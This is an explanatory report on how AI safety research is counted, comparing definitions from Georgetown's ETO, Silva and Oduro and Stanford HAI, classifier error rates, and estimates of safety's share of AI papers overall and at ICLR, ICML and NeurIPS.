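# How much AI research is about safety, how fast it has grown, and who produces it

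## What is being counted, and what counts as AI safety research?

AI safety research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend and how to prevent harm from malfunction, misuse or a loss of human control. It covers both systems already in use, such as an image-recognition program that fails in fog, and future systems that might act against their developers' wishes. Debates about the risks of AI often depend on how much of this research there is compared with other AI research, and one way to measure that is to count papers.

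AI safety research is harder to measure through its publications than research in fields with their own journals and subject codes. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes data on research in new technologies, found no authoritative journal for AI safety, no single category for it in the leading repositories and no widely accepted standard for what belongs to it, so ETO wrote its own definition before counting. Other groups did the same, and their definitions do not match. As a result, published figures for the size of the field can differ severalfold even if none contains a counting error.

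### How a count is made

Researchers count AI safety papers in four steps. First, they choose a corpus, the full set of papers they will examine. They then label each paper as safety research or something else. Next, they use affiliations, the organisations that authors list on a paper, to identify which countries and institutions produced it. Finally, they calculate safety research's share by dividing the number of safety papers by a total, usually all AI papers in the same corpus and period.

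The choice of corpus can determine whether a paper could be counted at all. ETO uses its Merged Academic Corpus, which draws on five sources and holds more than 280 million scholarly articles, including journal articles, working papers and preprints (papers posted online before peer review), according to the database's *Documentation*. For its Research Almanac, a public dashboard of research trends, ETO keeps only articles with an English title or abstract. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covers 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, seven of them on machine learning or language processing and three on AI ethics. It excludes workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports. A preprint that a company's safety team never submits to a conference can therefore appear in ETO's figures but will be missing from Silva and Oduro's. Neither set of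 figures includes articles published only in Chinese with no English title or abstract.

Measuring safety's share of AI research requires a careful count of all AI papers as well as of safety papers. The ten conferences accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025, so a topic whose share stayed constant would still have produced 2.9 times as many papers (20,160 ÷ 6,946). For this reason, Silva and Oduro report shares of all accepted papers for each year. They can look up how many papers each conference accepted, but ETO has no list of all AI papers. It identifies them with a model trained on the subject tags that authors and editors attach to papers in the arXiv preprint repository. A second model then identifies the safety papers among them, so both the safety count and the total are estimates. ETO also warns that its data for the most recent years are incomplete, because its sources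 take time to add new publications.

### Whole and fractional counting

Papers often have authors from several countries, such as two at American universities and one at a Chinese university, and there is more than one way to divide the credit among those countries.

| Method | United States | China | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fractional counting, by author | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
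| Fractional counting, by country | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Whole counting credits a paper once to each country that appears on it, however many of its authors work there. Fractional counting splits one unit of credit among the contributors. The Almanac uses whole counting for both countries and organisations. ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac gives the example of a paper with two authors at the University of Texas and one at the University of Tokyo, which counts once for the United States and once for Japan. The country credited depends on the address on the paper, not where the author was born, so if a professor moves from Texas to Tokyo, her earlier papers still count for the United States and her later ones count for Japan.

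Both methods are valid, but whole counting measures how much of the literature a country took part in, while fractional counting comes closer to how much of it the country produced. Suppose that of 100 papers, 40 have only American authors, 30 have only Chinese authors and 30 have both. Under whole counting, the United States has 70 papers and China has 60. These add up to 130 because the joint papers are counted twice, so 70% and 60% are not shares of a single total. If each country instead gets half the credit for each joint paper, the figures are 55 and 45. Whole counting also favours countries whose researchers often join foreign teams, since a country gets the same credit for one author out of ten as for all ten.

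In the Merged Academic Corpus as a whole, 21% of articles have no author data, and ETO cannot assign a country to 28% of the distinct organisations. An article without an affiliation still counts towards the total for its field but may be missing from the country and institution tables. Dividing a country's papers by the field total will therefore somewhat understate that country's share.

### ETO's broad definition

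ETO's definition covers work "focused on" making sure that AI systems carry out their "intended functions" well in real-world use, "with minimal adverse side effects". The reasoning is that a system's laboratory results may not hold up in practice, because the data may differ from the training data, the task may differ, or someone may feed the system malicious inputs.

What ETO counts as safety research depends on how it interprets several terms. *Focused on* means that safety must be the main subject, so a short statement of social impact at the end of an unrelated paper does not qualify it. The link to safe operation must also be direct. An argument that utilitarianism is better than rival moral theories would probably be excluded, even if it recommended the theory to AI developers, while a method for making a system follow utilitarian values would probably be included. Work on making AI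 more accurate or efficient in general is excluded for the same reason, although accuracy is related to reliability. Where developers have not stated a system's *intended function*, ETO makes reasonable inferences, such as that nobody intends a self-driving car to kill people. *Side effects* must follow directly from what a deployed system does, so a paper on how the spread of AI might eventually destabilise certain kinds of government would not count.

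AI safety research ordinarily includes work on robustness (whether a system keeps working when its inputs change or an attacker tampers with them), explainability, unwanted bias, and the testing, monitoring and control of deployed systems. It also includes alignment, the attempt to make a system's goals match human values and intentions, and research on systems that can work alongside people. Some measures outside the system itself also count, such as governance and user training.

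ETO's exclusions are less predictable. It leaves out most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, which means training models without exposing the personal data they learn from. It leaves out theoretical arguments about what fairness is, but includes methods for putting a particular idea of fairness into practice. It also excludes research agendas and studies of AI safety research, such as bibliometric counts of safety papers. Research on using AI to fight crime or detect network intrusions doesn't qualify either, because those problems exist independently of AI. If a paper's subject is unclear, the rule is to leave it out.

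ETO calls the definition "broad by design" and says it wanted to capture many plausible ideas of the field. That makes the Almanac useful for comparing countries or years by one fixed standard. But the total is a poor measure of how many people work on keeping very advanced AI under control, because a study of blurry hospital scans can count just as much as research on that problem.

### Narrower and wider alternatives

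Silva and Oduro give each paper one of four labels, based on its main focus. AI ethics covers harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which no one is accountable. AI safety covers work on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable systems to guard against misalignment, loss of control and misuse, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Reliability and explainable AI covers robustness, uncertainty and explanation for narrow or deployed models. Everything else is general machine learning. Nearly the same four classes, with "general capabilities" in place of general machine learning, have also been used to sort papers at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

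Silva and Oduro use this narrow definition to measure its consequences, not because they endorse it. They argue that this prevailing idea of AI safety ignores racism against Black people. They took the definition from the field's research agendas and from the safety frameworks in which leading AI companies set out the dangers that would make them add safeguards. They note that the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment of AI risks, covers a wider range, which it groups into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. A critic could object that the definition builds in part of their conclusion. They concede this about the class labels, so they also measured, without using those labels, where papers on race appeared and what vocabulary those papers used.

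The definition needs detailed rules for borderline cases. Research on robustness to attack counts as reliability when the system is a narrow vision model, but as safety when it is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Privacy-preserving learning counts as ethics, but an attack that extracts training data from a language model counts as safety. Work on social bias in a language model counts as ethics unless the paper treats it mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, counts as safety whenever it yields general insight into how models represent things or reason, even if the model studied is a toy. This last rule is broad for a definition meant to be narrow, because a paper can satisfy it without mentioning any danger.

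Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the state of AI, counts papers on "responsible AI", a broader category than AI safety. It defines responsible AI as practices and governance mechanisms that make systems safe, fair and beneficial and make them perform as intended. The underlying framework has fourteen dimensions, including safety, environmental sustainability and legal liability. For its paper counts, Stanford HAI searches six conferences and tracks four subtopics: privacy and data governance, fairness and bias, transparency and explainability, and security and safety. A paper can belong to several subtopics, so the 1,756 entries for 2025 represent 1,521 separate papers, of which 641 were on security and safety. The total of 1,521 is too broad to use as a count of "AI safety papers" because it includes privacy research, which ETO mostly excludes, and fairness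 research, which Silva and Oduro classify as ethics.

### Five papers under three definitions

Five invented papers make the differences concrete.

- An engineer shows that a few stickers on a stop sign make a car's camera read it as a speed limit, and proposes a defence.
- An economist finds that a credit-scoring model rejects applicants from one ethnic group more often than equally reliable applicants from another, and corrects it.
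- A security team finds jailbreaks, wordings that get a chatbot to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse.
- A laboratory traces the internal signals that a language model uses when it judges whether a sentence is true.
- A lawyer proposes that governments license companies before they train very powerful models.

| Invented paper | ETO: AI safety? | Silva and Oduro: which class? | Stanford HAI: closest responsible AI subtopic |
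|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on road signs | Yes | Reliability | Security and safety |
| Bias in credit scoring | Yes | Ethics | Fairness and bias |
| Jailbreaks of a chatbot | Yes | Safety | Security and safety |
| Interpretability of a language model | Probably | Safety | Transparency and explainability |
| Licensing proposal | Unsettled, leaning no | Safety or ethics, depending on the harm | Unsettled |

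The sticker paper is a clear example of an adversarial input, which ETO lists under robustness. Because it concerns a narrow vision system, it counts as reliability research under Silva and Oduro's rule, even though a misread stop sign could kill someone. Their rule depends on the kind of system and the kind of risk, not on how severe an individual accident could be. The credit paper is equally clear, since ETO gives discrimination by a credit-scoring system as an example of a result that designers presumably do not intend, and Stanford HAI uses a bank's audit of such a model to illustrate fairness.

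Only the jailbreak paper looks like safety research from all three points of view, and one of ETO's rules might still exclude it. Under that rule, papers whose value rests mainly on better benchmark scores are less likely to qualify, and some jailbreak papers do little more than report a higher success rate on a standard set of forbidden questions.

Interpretability is hard to classify. ETO lists explainability but does not mention interpretability by name. Many researchers use the words interchangeably, but explaining a decision to the person it affects differs from studying how a network works internally. Stanford HAI describes explainability as giving an understandable rationale for a system's outputs, which fits the first activity better than the second. ETO also requires a direct connection with safe operation, so an annotator could reasonably reject a purely descriptive study.

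No published rule fully settles whether the licensing proposal counts as AI safety research. ETO says that public policy research is less likely to qualify, even when it discusses AI safety, because it targets other people's incentives rather than dealing directly with how to build or deploy a safe system. But the same document lists governance interventions among the work that ordinarily qualifies, so a proposal that specified how companies must test their models might count, while a bare argument for licensing probably would not. Silva and Oduro have policy categories under both safety and ethics, so the label depends on whether the lawyer worries more about losing control of powerful systems or about how those systems treat citizens. The paper gets only one label even if the lawyer worries equally about both. Stanford HAI includes governance in its framework, but the paper doesn't clearly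 fit any of its four subtopics.

The whole Stanford column is also uncertain because the framework describes what responsible AI is, but a keyword search determines which papers are counted. The sticker paper fits the framework but would be left out if it contained none of the search terms.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, sorted conference papers into safety and ethics, using a definition of safety that included robustness, uncertainty and verification. Silva and Oduro later matched 4,317 of those papers to their own corpus. The two studies largely agreed about ethics, with 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled ethics receiving the same label in Silva and Oduro's study. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled safety, Silva and Oduro's study labelled only 27% safety. It labelled another 31% reliability, as expected from the difference in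 definitions, and 10% ethics.

The remaining 32% were classed as general machine learning, with no focus on safety, ethics or reliability. Silva and Oduro say that these papers use the vocabulary of safety in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training systems by reward. If Silva and Oduro are right, the gap exists partly because people disagree about what safety means, and partly because the labelling method let in papers that few people would call safety research on any definition.

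### Three ways of labelling papers

Nobody can read tens of thousands of papers by hand, so every large count uses software to label them. Precision and recall measure how well the software does this. Precision is the fraction of papers labelled as safety papers that are labelled correctly. Recall is the fraction of all safety papers that the software finds. If a field has 100 safety papers and the software labels 80 papers as safety, 60 of them correctly, its precision is 60 ÷ 80, or 75%, and its recall is 60 ÷ 100, or 60%.

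The two together determine how far a total is off. The number of correct finds equals the labelled total times precision, and it also equals the true total times recall. Therefore

$$\text{labelled total} = \text{true total} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

In the example, this gives 100 × 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 80. When precision and recall are equal, the number of papers wrongly included equals the number wrongly left out, so the total is right even if many individual labels are wrong. The same labels can therefore be good enough to measure the size of a field but too inaccurate for compiling a reading list.

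Keyword search is the oldest and simplest method. A researcher writes a list of terms and counts the papers that contain them. This method tends to miss papers that describe the same subject in other words. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) compared a keyword search for AI papers, a broader target than AI safety, with the labels of a language model given the full texts. The keywords had a precision of 79.4% and a recall of 62.1%. They flagged 10,946 papers, 22% fewer than the 14,004 the language model identified. The test treated the language model's labels as correct, so the model's mistakes count against the keywords.

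Adding search terms raises recall but lowers precision. *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (2026) describes this tradeoff in materials science, where highly specific search terms for glass density data would discard most of the records and broad ones bring in many irrelevant papers. AI safety has the additional problem that its central terms are common words with other meanings. Silva and Oduro point out that "alignment" can refer to human values or to laying one image over another, and "bias" can refer to a social wrong or a property of a statistical estimate.

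A trained classifier learns from examples instead of using a fixed list. ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety or not. They combined these with 15,000 unmarked AI articles and wrote 83 rough rules for identifying safety papers. Most of the rules looked for words in the title or abstract, or for details such as the year and place of publication; 14 used groups of articles with similar wording. No single rule was reliable, so ETO used them together to give provisional labels to the whole training set, then trained a statistical model on those labels. This technique, called weak supervision, greatly reduces the number of articles people have to read and label.

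A trained classifier can weigh many clues at once, which a keyword list cannot, but its errors typically come from its training examples. It reproduces the judgement of the people who labelled the articles and the vocabulary of the years the articles came from. It can therefore easily miss a subject that was named only after training, which is a concern in a field whose terms change so quickly. Missing text also limits it. About half of all articles in the Merged Academic Corpus have no abstract, which leaves little more than a title to classify, although the proportion is probably lower among recent AI papers.

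The newest method gives a language model a written definition and has it read every abstract. It handles ambiguous words much better, and researchers can change the definition without labeling thousands of new examples. Silva and Oduro used two passes. The first was quick and kept every doubtful paper, because the second could remove irrelevant papers but not recover missed ones. The second used much longer instructions to judge how central the safety concern was to each remaining paper. It confirmed 2,182 of the 3,172 papers the first pass had kept (69%) as safety research.

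That drop of almost a third, with the same corpus and definition, shows that this method's results depend on how strict the instructions are. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (2024) tested this effect on medical literature reviews by giving six language models six differently worded prompts. Recall varied significantly with the wording, and prompts that favoured inclusion brought in more records. A published count that relies on a language model is therefore hard to interpret without the prompt.

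Some studies combine keyword searches with classification by a language model. Roytburg and Miller wrote 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, kept the papers that matched at least one, and had a language model check whether each paper belonged. The model can remove false matches but cannot add papers that the keywords missed, so recall can be no higher than with the keywords alone.

High precision is hard to achieve with any method because safety papers are rare. If 2,000 of 100,000 AI papers concern safety, a classifier that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others will return 1,600 correct papers and 1,960 wrong ones. Its precision is then 45%, and its total is 78% too high. If half of the 100,000 papers were about safety, the same classifier's precision would be about 98%. A precision score measured on a sample rich in safety papers therefore overstates how precise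 the classifier will be on the whole literature.

### How far ETO's annotators agreed

All these measures depend on knowing the right answer for each article. To test how consistently its definition could be applied, ETO had colleagues at the same Georgetown research centre independently mark 256 of the articles a second time. The first and second markers used the same written rules and agreed on 75% of the articles, or about 192. They gave opposite answers for the other 64 or so.

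With only two possible labels, some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, subtracts the agreement expected by chance and rescales the rest so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. ETO reports only the raw percentage, but a plausible range for kappa can be estimated by assuming how often the annotators used each label. If both marked half of the articles as safety, chance alone would produce 50% agreement and kappa would be (0.75 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.50. If both marked 30% as safety, chance agreement would be 58% and kappa about 0.40. Values in this range are usually considered fair to moderate.

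ETO's sample probably had more than its share of borderline cases, because it drew articles from conferences and workshops close to safety as well as from AI research in general. Agreement should be higher across all AI research, where most papers are plainly about something else, so the result doesn't show that a quarter of ETO's labels are wrong. Carelessness also seems an unlikely explanation, since ETO had revised the definition through several rounds of trial annotation. More likely, informed people agree on the core of AI safety but differ over a wide range of borderline cases, including the licensing proposal and the purely descriptive interpretability study. Written rules don't remove such differences between language models either. When Silva and Oduro had two models judge whether safety or ethics was central enough to a paper, kappa was 0.46.

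How much the disagreements affect the total depends on whether they cancel out, which a single percentage does not show. If each of ETO's two annotators said yes to 32 of the 64 disputed articles, both would report the same number of safety papers. If one of them said yes to all 64, their totals would differ by 64, a quarter of the sample. Disagreements that cancel out make individual labels unreliable but barely change the share of papers counted as safety research. When they all go one way, the annotators are in effect using different definitions of the field, and a larger sample would not bring their totals closer.

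## How much of all AI research is about safety?

By ETO's broad definition, safety makes up 2% to 3% of English-language AI research. ETO published the 2% figure with two editions of the Almanac, and its country tables for the newest edition imply about 3%. Rounding explains part of the difference, but the classifier is a larger source of uncertainty, because ETO tested it on a small set of articles that does not resemble AI research as a whole.

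### Estimates from three editions

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 safety articles for 2017–2022, or 2% of AI research. ETO's *The state of global AI research* gave a total of about 1.2 million AI articles for the same years, which makes the safety share 2.5%. ETO also found about 400,000 computer vision articles and said they were 32% of the total, which implies 1.25 million AI articles and a safety share of 2.4%. The unrounded share was probably just below 2.5%, which rounds to the reported 2%.

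ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* raised the count to about 45,000 for 2018–2023 and again put the share at about 2%. That percentage is hard to reconcile with the other editions. For 45,000 articles to round to 2%, the total number of AI articles must have been more than 1.8 million (45,000 ÷ 0.025), about 50% more than in the previous edition. A total of 1.5 million, roughly midway between the totals in the neighbouring editions, would make the share 3%. ETO may therefore have understated the share for 2018–2023, although changes to its corpus between editions could also explain the mismatch.

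ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, which introduced the 2019–2024 edition, gives no figures for safety, but the world total can be estimated from the Almanac's country tables. ETO credits American organisations with 11,829 safety articles, or 21% of the world total, so the total is about 56,000 (11,829 ÷ 0.21). Because ETO rounds to whole percentages, the American share could be anywhere from 20.5% to 21.5%, and the total from 55,000 to 57,700. Germany's 2,588 articles are listed as 5%, which means at least 4.5%, and this lowers the upper limit to 57,500.

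The figures for top-cited papers support this result. The 1,643 American articles are 30% of these papers and the 916 Chinese articles are 16%, which implies a total of about 5,560 top-cited articles. Top-cited papers are a tenth of each year's output, so the full total should be near 55,600.

The total for AI research can be estimated the same way. ETO lists 459,932 AI articles with Chinese affiliations (25% of the total) and 261,681 with American ones (14%), which implies a total of between 1.80 and 1.88 million. Safety's share is therefore about 3.0% (56,000 ÷ 1.84 million), or 2.9% to 3.2% allowing for rounding.

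Two other topics allow a check on the method. ETO announced roughly 23,000 articles on autonomy, which includes self-driving technology, and its country table for that topic implies 22,300 to 22,800. ETO also announced nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine, roughly 10% of AI research. Those two figures would put the total at 2 million AI articles and the safety share at 2.8%. But ETO's country table for medicine implies only about 187,000 articles, so 2 million is slightly too high.

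| Edition | Safety articles | All AI articles | Share stated by ETO | Share calculated from ETO's counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | About 1.2 million | 2% | 2.4–2.5% |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | Not stated | About 2% | – |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 (calculated) | About 1.84 million (calculated) | – | 2.9–3.2% |

The share therefore rose by about 0.6 percentage points between the first and last editions, less than the full point that "2%" and "3%" suggest. The editions overlap, so their counts cannot be combined into a longer series. They also use different versions of the corpus. According to ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, removing one commercial source, Web of Science, reduced the number of publications in the corpus by roughly 7%. ETO found the loss relatively uniform across fields and regions. A uniform loss would not change the share, because it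 would reduce the safety count and the AI total by the same proportion.

In the 2019–2024 edition, ETO counted about 2.4 times as many articles on safety as on autonomy. Safety had fewer than half as many as large language models, which had more than 130,000, and less than a third as many as medical AI. These topics overlap, since a paper on jailbreaking a chatbot can count under both safety and language models.

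### How ETO's classifier works

ETO divided its 2,806 hand-labelled and 15,000 unlabelled articles into a development set (15%), a validation set (15%) and a training set (70%).

Staff used the development set to write the labelling rules. A rule might, for example, mark any article with "adversarial examples" in its title as safety. ETO kept only rules with a precision of at least 74% on the development set, which left 83. These rules covered 99% of the development set, and an average of 5.3 rules applied to each article. The rules gave conflicting labels on 10.5% of articles.

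ETO then fitted a logistic regression to the provisional labels from the rules. This standard statistical model gives each feature of an article a weight, adds up the weights and converts the sum into a probability. It can use clues that are not in the rules, such as other words that tend to appear in the same papers.

On the validation set, about a quarter of the articles the model labelled as safety were not safety papers according to the annotators (73.1% precision). The model missed about a fifth of the articles the annotators considered safety papers (79.8% recall).

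If the same precision and recall held across all AI research, the errors would nearly cancel, and the true total would be about 51,000 (56,000 × 0.731 ÷ 0.798), or 2.8% of AI research. But there is good reason to doubt that the validation scores hold that widely.

### How errors change the share

Since most AI papers are not about safety, the share is very sensitive to the false-positive rate, the fraction of non-safety papers that the classifier wrongly labels as safety. Let *p* be the true share of safety papers, *q* the share that the classifier labels as safety, *R* its recall and *f* its false-positive rate. The labelled papers consist of real safety papers that the classifier found and other papers that it flagged by mistake:

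$$q = Rp + f(1-p)$$

Solving for the true share gives

$$p = \frac{q-f}{R-f}$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to correct estimates of how common a disease is. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected people (about 3%). The corrected estimate was 2.4%. Its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, partly because the validation study included so few uninfected people.

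ETO's share is just as exposed to small errors. With recall at 79.8%, the formula gives the following true shares:

| False-positive rate | True share if ETO labels 2% | True share if ETO labels 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.5% | 1.9% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 1.5% | 0.6% | 1.9% |

The classifier misses a fifth of safety papers, so ETO's figures would be too low if there were no false positives. But even a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 18,000 of the 1.84 million AI articles, which is about a third of all the articles ETO labelled as safety.

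ETO does not report the false-positive rate, but its other scores are enough to calculate it for the validation set. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. ETO's model had an F1 of 76.3% for safety papers, and its F1 scores for safety and non-safety papers averaged 82.5%, so its F1 for non-safety papers was 88.7% (2 × 82.5 − 76.3).

Now take 100 safety papers from the validation set, along with the corresponding number of others:

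- The model finds 79.8 of the safety papers and misses 20.2.
- At a precision of 73.1%, it labels 109.2 papers as safety in all (79.8 ÷ 0.731), so 29.4 of its labels are wrong.
- An F1 of 88.7% for non-safety papers requires it to reject about 195 of them correctly.

So the validation set had about 224 non-safety papers (195 + 29.4) for every 100 safety papers, which means safety papers made up 31% of it (100 ÷ 324). The false-positive rate was 13% (29.4 ÷ 224).

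The classifier's false positive rate cannot be 13% across the whole literature, because it would then have wrongly flagged more than 230,000 of the 1.84 million AI articles, four times as many as it labelled as safety in total. Entering 13% in the formula with a labelled share of 3% gives a true share of minus 15%. Edwards and colleagues explain that a result below zero means the error rates could not have produced the observed share, perhaps because the validation data do not represent the population under study.

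This is probably because ETO drew part of its sample from venues close to safety, where many of the other papers resemble safety research. A classifier will rarely mislabel a paper on compressing images or forecasting electricity demand as a safety paper.

This also means that precision across all AI research could be higher or lower than the 73.1% measured in validation. Safety papers are about a tenth as common in AI research as in the validation set, which lowers precision, but the other papers are easier to reject, which raises it. These effects would cancel at a false-positive rate of about 0.8%. At a rate of 0.3%, precision would be around 90% and the true share of safety papers 3.4%, while at 1.5%, precision would be about half and the true share 1.9%. ETO acknowledges that the model sometimes produces false positives and calls its numbers estimates, but has not published a precision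 figure for the literature as a whole.

Recall is uncertain too. If ETO split its hand-labelled articles in the same proportions as the rest, the validation set included only about 420 of them, of which about 130 were safety papers. With a sample that small, the margin of error is about plus or minus seven percentage points for both precision and recall. Recall could also be lower on papers from ordinary journals, which may describe safety problems in less familiar terms than safety workshop papers. If recall were 60% and the false-positive rate 0.5%, a labelled share of 3% would correspond to a true share of 4.2%.

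These calculations suggest that safety plausibly made up roughly 2% to 4% of AI research in 2019–2024. A share as high as 10% is very unlikely. If 10% of papers were about safety, the classifier would have to miss 70% of those papers to label only 3% of all papers as safety, even if it produced no false positives.

### How many AI papers are there?

*Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023), from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which ETO is part of, compared four ways of finding AI papers. One was the kind of classifier that ETO uses, trained on arXiv's subject tags. It had a precision of 89% and a recall of 87% on arXiv papers that were not in its training data. Those errors almost cancel, so a count of AI papers with these error rates would be about 2% too low (0.87 ÷ 0.89 = 0.98). But AI papers made up under 4% of the full corpus, so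 a small false-positive rate could distort this total as well.

The other three methods were a keyword search, a system that matches papers to fields described in Wikipedia articles, and a search for groups of papers linked by citations. The four methods each found between 1.7 and 2.7 million AI publications since 2010. Five million publications appeared in at least one of the four sets, but only about 595,000 appeared in all of them. An ideal method would find every paper from leading AI conferences. The arXiv-trained classifier found 81% of them, the highest share of the four, and the keyword search found 50%. There is no agreed list of AI papers against which to measure safety's share.

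The smallest of the four totals was 36% below the classifier's. If the AI total for 2019–2024 fell by that much and every safety article remained, safety's share would rise from 3% to 4.8%. But a stricter test for AI research would also exclude some safety articles, and if it excluded 36% of them, the share would stay at 3%.

ETO also runs its safety classifier only on papers that its AI classifier accepts, so a safety paper that the AI classifier rejects is missing from both counts. The conference papers it rejected include one about releasing data without exposing individuals' information and another about correcting selection bias in statistical inference. It could reject AI safety papers that read more like statistics, law or philosophy. Such rejections would reduce the safety count by a larger percentage than the AI total if safety papers are more likely than other AI papers to come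 from outside computer science.

### Research missing from the count

The Almanac's English-language rule may exclude fewer articles than it appears to, because many Chinese articles have English abstracts. When Schoeberl and colleagues searched for AI papers with both English and Chinese keywords, 26% of the publications they found had a title or abstract in Chinese, but 96% had one in English. They used an older version of the corpus with better coverage of China. Chinese policies have since made it difficult for ETO to get Chinese-language publication data, and many articles in Chinese journals are now missing from its corpus.

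Adding the missing articles would probably lower safety's share. In the Almanac, 1.5% of AI articles with a Chinese affiliation are about safety (6,772 ÷ 459,932), half the world share. Adding another 500,000 Chinese AI articles with the same share would lower the world figure from 3.0% to 2.7%. The missing journals may have a higher share than the Chinese articles already covered, but it would have to be about twice as high to raise the world figure.

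ETO notes that companies and militaries may never publish their work and says it has no way of knowing how much unpublished research exists. AI companies do private research both on safety and on making their systems more capable, so safety's share of published research could be higher or lower than its share of all research. It would be higher if companies published their safety findings but kept commercially valuable methods secret, and lower if much of their safety work went into internal testing. ETO's corpus consists of works from journals, preprint repositories and similar venues, so it probably also misses safety research that appears only in a blog post or on a company web page.

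Late indexing mainly affects the most recent two years, and it makes both the safety count and the AI total too low. If the delays are equal, these errors cancel in each year's share. But if safety's share has been rising, the six-year average will still be slightly too low, because the missing articles come mostly from the years when the share was highest.

### How outsiders could check the estimate

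ETO's corpus is not public, because it contains commercial data. But ETO applies the same classifiers to OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly works, and publishes the results. Each work has a label for whether it is AI research and, if so, another for whether it is about safety. CSET (2026) released a version of these labels in May 2026 as a free 2.8-gigabyte download. A count from this file would not match the Almanac exactly, because OpenAlex is only one of the corpus's five sources.

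Someone could fairly easily measure the classifier's precision by drawing a random sample of 400 articles labelled as safety, reading their abstracts and judging them by ETO's written definition. The estimate would be accurate to within about five percentage points, which would resolve most of the uncertainty about false positives.

Measuring recall would be much harder, because missed safety papers are scattered among many other papers. If the true share is 2.8% and the classifier misses a fifth of safety papers, a random sample of 1,000 rejected AI articles would contain only five or six of them. A reader who mistook 1% of the other articles for safety research would add about ten false finds, more than the real ones. A useful test would therefore need a sample of many thousands, and several readers for each doubtful paper, since ETO's own annotators disagreed on a quarter of the articles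 that two people labelled. The sample would also have to include articles that the AI classifier rejected, because the safety classifier was never run on them.

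## How much of the work at leading machine learning conferences is about safety?

By a narrow definition, about 6% of the papers at leading machine learning conferences in 2025 were about AI safety, up from less than 1% in 2020. The figure for 2026 so far is 8.3%. Two counts give nearly the same yearly figures, but they use closely related methods. Keyword searches of broader categories show a much flatter trend.

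### Why conferences give a cleaner total

Machine learning researchers publish much of their best-known work at conferences rather than in journals. The three main general conferences are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Each publishes a list of the papers it accepts, so the total is known, whereas estimates of the number of AI papers in the whole literature can differ by a million depending on the search method. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions that year. Silva and Oduro's corpus contains 5,286 NeurIPS papers for 2025.

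Conference papers are also easy to date. Each belongs to one year's programme, so late indexing doesn't lower the latest figures as it does in ETO's Almanac.

A list of accepted papers leaves out those that reviewers rejected. The three conferences usually accept 20% to 30% of submissions, and if reviewers turned down safety papers more often than others, safety's share of accepted papers would be lower than its share of submissions. Counts of main tracks also miss papers elsewhere in the programme. Silva and Oduro leave out tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a new test for dangerous behaviour in chatbots might well appear.

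### Three conferences, 2019–2026

One count covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 until the summer of 2026. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes, including narrowly defined AI safety. It then assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to the paper.

| Year | Papers on safety | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
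|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Over the whole period, 2,328 papers (4.2%) were about safety, and the shares at the three conferences were similar. The early figures are less reliable because they are based on few safety papers. Three wrong labels in 2019 would change that year's share by a third. Random mistakes matter much less in 2026, which had 999 safety papers, but a model that consistently labelled too many or too few papers as safety would still distort the result.

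The 2026 row does not yet include NeurIPS, which runs from 6 to 13 December in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS, 2026). NeurIPS is the largest of the three conferences, with 7,896 main-track papers, against 6,352 for ICML and 5,355 for ICLR (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026). Adding it would bring the year's total to 19,875 papers, 40% of them from NeurIPS.

The 2026 share could still change somewhat, depending on NeurIPS. The combined share will be 7.4% if 6% of NeurIPS papers are about safety, and 9.0% if 10% are. It would fall back to its 2025 level only if fewer than 3% of NeurIPS papers were about safety, a steep drop from recent years.

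Sokolov and Kogan's figures for ICML and ICLR 2026 add up to 11,707, which is 272 fewer than the total in the table. Using their total would raise the share only from 8.3% to 8.5%.

The code for this count is public, along with the instructions given to the model and its reasoning for every paper, so anyone can look up a label and dispute it. However, the summary of the results doesn't report precision or recall, so there is no direct measure of how often the model was wrong.

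### Ten conferences, 2020–2025

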